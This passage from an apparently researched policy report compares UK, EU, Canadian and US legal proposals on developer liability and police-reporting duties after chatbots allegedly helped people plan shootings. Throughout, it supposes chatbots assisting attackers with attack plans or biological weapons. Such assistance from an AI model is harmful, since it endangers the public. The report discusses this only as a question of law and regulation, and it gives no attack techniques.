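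In March the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, including content promoting terrorism or violence, punishable by up to five years in prison. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the amendments would have required companies to assess risks before release, but the government preferred regulation to a new crime. Regulation seems the better choice for general-purpose models, since even a careful developer can't guarantee what its model will write.

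### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly defines software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. Member states must adopt the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products companies put on the market after that date. As under American strict liability, bystanders can sue, and a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link but not carelessness.

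The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to ease fault-based claims in AI cases, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The product rules therefore remain the main EU-wide route to compensation.

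Families of shooting victims would still face two difficulties. First, the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so developers could argue, as they do in America, that the complaint is really about words. Second, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a child's mistake, but a planned murder hardly fits that description. A court could nevertheless find a chatbot defective if people were entitled to expect it to refuse to help plan an attack. The attacker's role then wouldn't reduce the company's liability, because the directive rules out a reduction when a defect and a third person's act together cause the damage.

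Precautions protect a developer only if they make the product safe enough, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes weights would qualify, but a company that publishes them to win customers for its paid services might not.

The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online requires hosting services to remove such content within an hour of an official order. Member states can fine a company that persistently fails to do so up to 4 percent of its global turnover. The regulation applies to content that users supply and the service spreads to the public, so it does not cover a plan that a model writes in a private conversation.

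The Digital Services Act, a broader EU law, comes closer to a duty to warn. It requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a past, present or likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If a chatbot that stores a user's messages counts as a hosting service, its developer would have to report in the flagged-account case. That classification is uncertain because the company's own model writes half of the conversation. The argument for reporting is strongest when the plan appears in the user's own messages, which the company didn't write.

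### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a digital safety regulator and set rules for social media and chatbots. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) lists duties to act responsibly, protect children and be transparent. The provision most relevant to the Tumbler Ridge shooting would require companies to report their criteria and procedures for notifying police about dangerous users, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). This is much less demanding than reporting every threat, but it would let the regulator and the public see whether a company's threshold for notifying police was too high.

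The bill was at second reading in the House of Commons in the summer, and it doesn't appear to have become law by 5 December. In September Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. DLA Piper (2026) observes that the scope of the duties is largely unknown because much would depend on later regulations.

Supporters of the bill think OpenAI's silence shows why companies shouldn't set their own rules. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, said the company had "made an egregious human error" (The Star, *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

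Geist (2026), a law professor who writes about technology, had warned in March that making companies liable for not reporting private conversations to police would create new risks. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that C-34 could create such risks even without an explicit duty to report, because unclear obligations, combined with penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue, would encourage companies to monitor users and pass more conversations to the police. This is a reasonable worry, because a company rarely faces consequences for reporting a harmless user. The regulator could reduce the incentive by also penalizing careless reports.

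Ordinary Canadian negligence law matters too if OpenAI persuades the judge to send the Tumbler Ridge suits to British Columbia. Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and the province's wrongful-death statute doesn't compensate relatives for grief. Families who lost children could recover much less there than an American jury might award.

### Florida's plan for corporate crimes

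On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products "aid or abet" crimes (News Service of Florida, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship, in which an outsider supervises the company's conduct. The legislature would have to pass a bill, and its next regular session begins in March 2027.

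Uthmeier argues that companies must answer for how they design and control their technology (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). A company can't go to prison and may ignore a small fine, so a monitor who can change its procedures could do more good than a fine. The plan would also address the weakness in the present investigation, which depends on finding a guilty person inside OpenAI.

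The bill's effect would depend on the mental state it required. If prosecutors still had to prove that an employee intended the crime, the bill would mostly add penalties to a charge they can rarely prove. If the chatbot's answer were enough to convict, a company could be guilty in the stranger case even after taking every reasonable precaution. That version would also face a serious First Amendment challenge when the crime consisted of words, because *Counterman* requires at least recklessness even for threats.

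Florida could borrow a compromise from Britain's Bribery Act 2010. Under that law, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar statute could punish a developer for failing to prevent its model from helping with a violent crime, with a defense for developers that had tested the model and reviewed serious flags. Prosecutors wouldn't need to find a guilty employee, and the company would have a reason to keep records of its precautions.

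### The Illinois shield

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would protect developers from some of the largest claims. The developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. A model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

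A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The shield therefore wouldn't have covered OpenAI in Florida or Tumbler Ridge, where the harm was far below the threshold. It would matter in the stranger case if the attacker used a model's answers to make a biological weapon. To hold the developer liable, his victims would then have to prove recklessness or intent, not just negligence.

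OpenAI supported the bill, saying it focused on reducing serious risks while keeping the technology available. A shield also gives companies a reason to publish safety plans and protects them from a claim that could bankrupt them over a mistake. Critics quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* call the bill unusually permissive. They have the better argument, because the main condition is publishing a protocol, and a company could publish a good one and then carelessly fail to follow it. The shield would also remove negligence liability for harms that exceed what many companies can pay, where the incentive to take care is already too weak.

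SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, which usually means a bill has stalled. The legislature passed SB 315 instead, which requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents and undergo annual outside audits. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, state officials enforce SB 315 and victims can't sue under it, but it doesn't shield developers from liability as SB 3444 would. Another Illinois bill, the AI Product Liability Act, would let people sue over defective AI systems.

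### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let victims sue an AI developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise. They could also sue over a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if the developer had taken care. The bill would leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

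The bill's supporters want AI companies to face the same incentives as carmakers. It would settle whether an AI system is a product, which could save plaintiffs years of argument. Opponents fear that developers would respond by restricting useful answers. A statute also can't remove a First Amendment defence to a claim about words, and a family suing over a killing would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to it.

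Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill in 2023, which would have removed Section 230 protection from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. That December, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a recorded vote. The bill would have assured victims that Section 230 did not bar such claims, but it probably would have changed few cases about attack plans, because Section 230 is already a poor fit for answers that an AI composes. Its wording could matter more to a social media site if a user polished his own post with the site's built-in AI tool. Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham have since proposed repealing all of Section 230, with the repeal taking effect after two years.

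Other proposals would limit the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026, recommending that Congress bar states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. That would seem to forbid Florida's plan. The recommendations would also let states keep enforcing general laws, so it is less clear whether they would stop an ordinary negligence suit or a prosecution under Florida's existing law on aiding crimes.

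Supporters of a single national rule argue that developers can't easily build a different model for each state. Critics reply that blocking state laws before Congress adopts its own protections would leave victims less protected than they are now. Congress doesn't appear to have enacted any of these proposals by 5 December. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

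### A duty to report threats

American law already requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they have actual knowledge of it (18 U.S.C. § 2258A). The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. The statute expressly doesn't require providers to search for the material.

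This limit helps prosecutors under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a law compelled a company to search its users' messages, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and exclude evidence it found without a warrant. Prosecutors have had trouble even with voluntary searches. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email, and the national centre opened the email and three other attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that the centre acted as part of the government and searched further than AOL had. The Ninth Circuit ruled similarly in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), where an official opened images that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed.

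A duty to report threats would be safest from legal challenge if it began when an employee had read the conversation and if the report contained only what the employee had seen. A law that made companies scan every conversation would be much more vulnerable, and prosecutors could lose their best evidence against an attacker if one challenge succeeded.

Threats are also harder to recognize than abuse images, which software can match to known copies. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* adds that police in Tumbler Ridge knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the guns in her home, whereas OpenAI had only her conversations. CIGI uses this to question companies'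 judgement, but it also supports reporting, since the police could have combined her messages with what they knew.

Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a related duty in 2015, which would have required online companies to report terrorist activity they knew about. Senator Ron Wyden objected that companies could avoid the duty by not looking for such activity, and the proposal never became law. The same problem would arise with chatbots unless the law also required a reasonable system for reviewing serious flags. That requirement would raise the Fourth Amendment question again, though courts would probably be more tolerant if companies could choose their own methods and the law aimed to stop their products from helping attackers rather than to collect evidence.

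### Knowledge, precautions and monitoring

The American proposals differ most in what a victim or prosecutor would have to prove and in how they would treat a company that looks for dangerous users.

| Proposal | Mental state | Whether precautions protect the company | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's plan | Depends on the bill | Only if the bill includes such a defence | Discourages it if guilt requires knowledge |
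| Illinois SB 3444 | Recklessness or intent removes the shield | Yes, but publishing documents may be enough | Discourages it slightly, since warnings can help prove recklessness |
| AI LEAD Act | None for the strict claim, negligence for careless design | Yes for careless design, less so for the strict claim | Encourages it where it would make the product safer |
| Removing Section 230 protection | Leaves other law unchanged | Leaves other law unchanged | Little direct effect |
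| Overriding state law | Could block state claims whatever the company knew | Depends on what replaces state law | Discourages it if nothing does |
| Reporting known threats | Actual knowledge | Yes, if the company reports | Discourages it unless the company must also review flags |

None of these proposals combines a duty to review serious flags with protection for a company that reviews them properly and makes an honest mistake. Such a rule would suit the flagged-account case, because the company could no longer benefit from leaving conversations unread, and its reviewers wouldn't need to report novelists just to be safe. It would not help in the downloaded-model case, where a statute would have to rely on testing before release.
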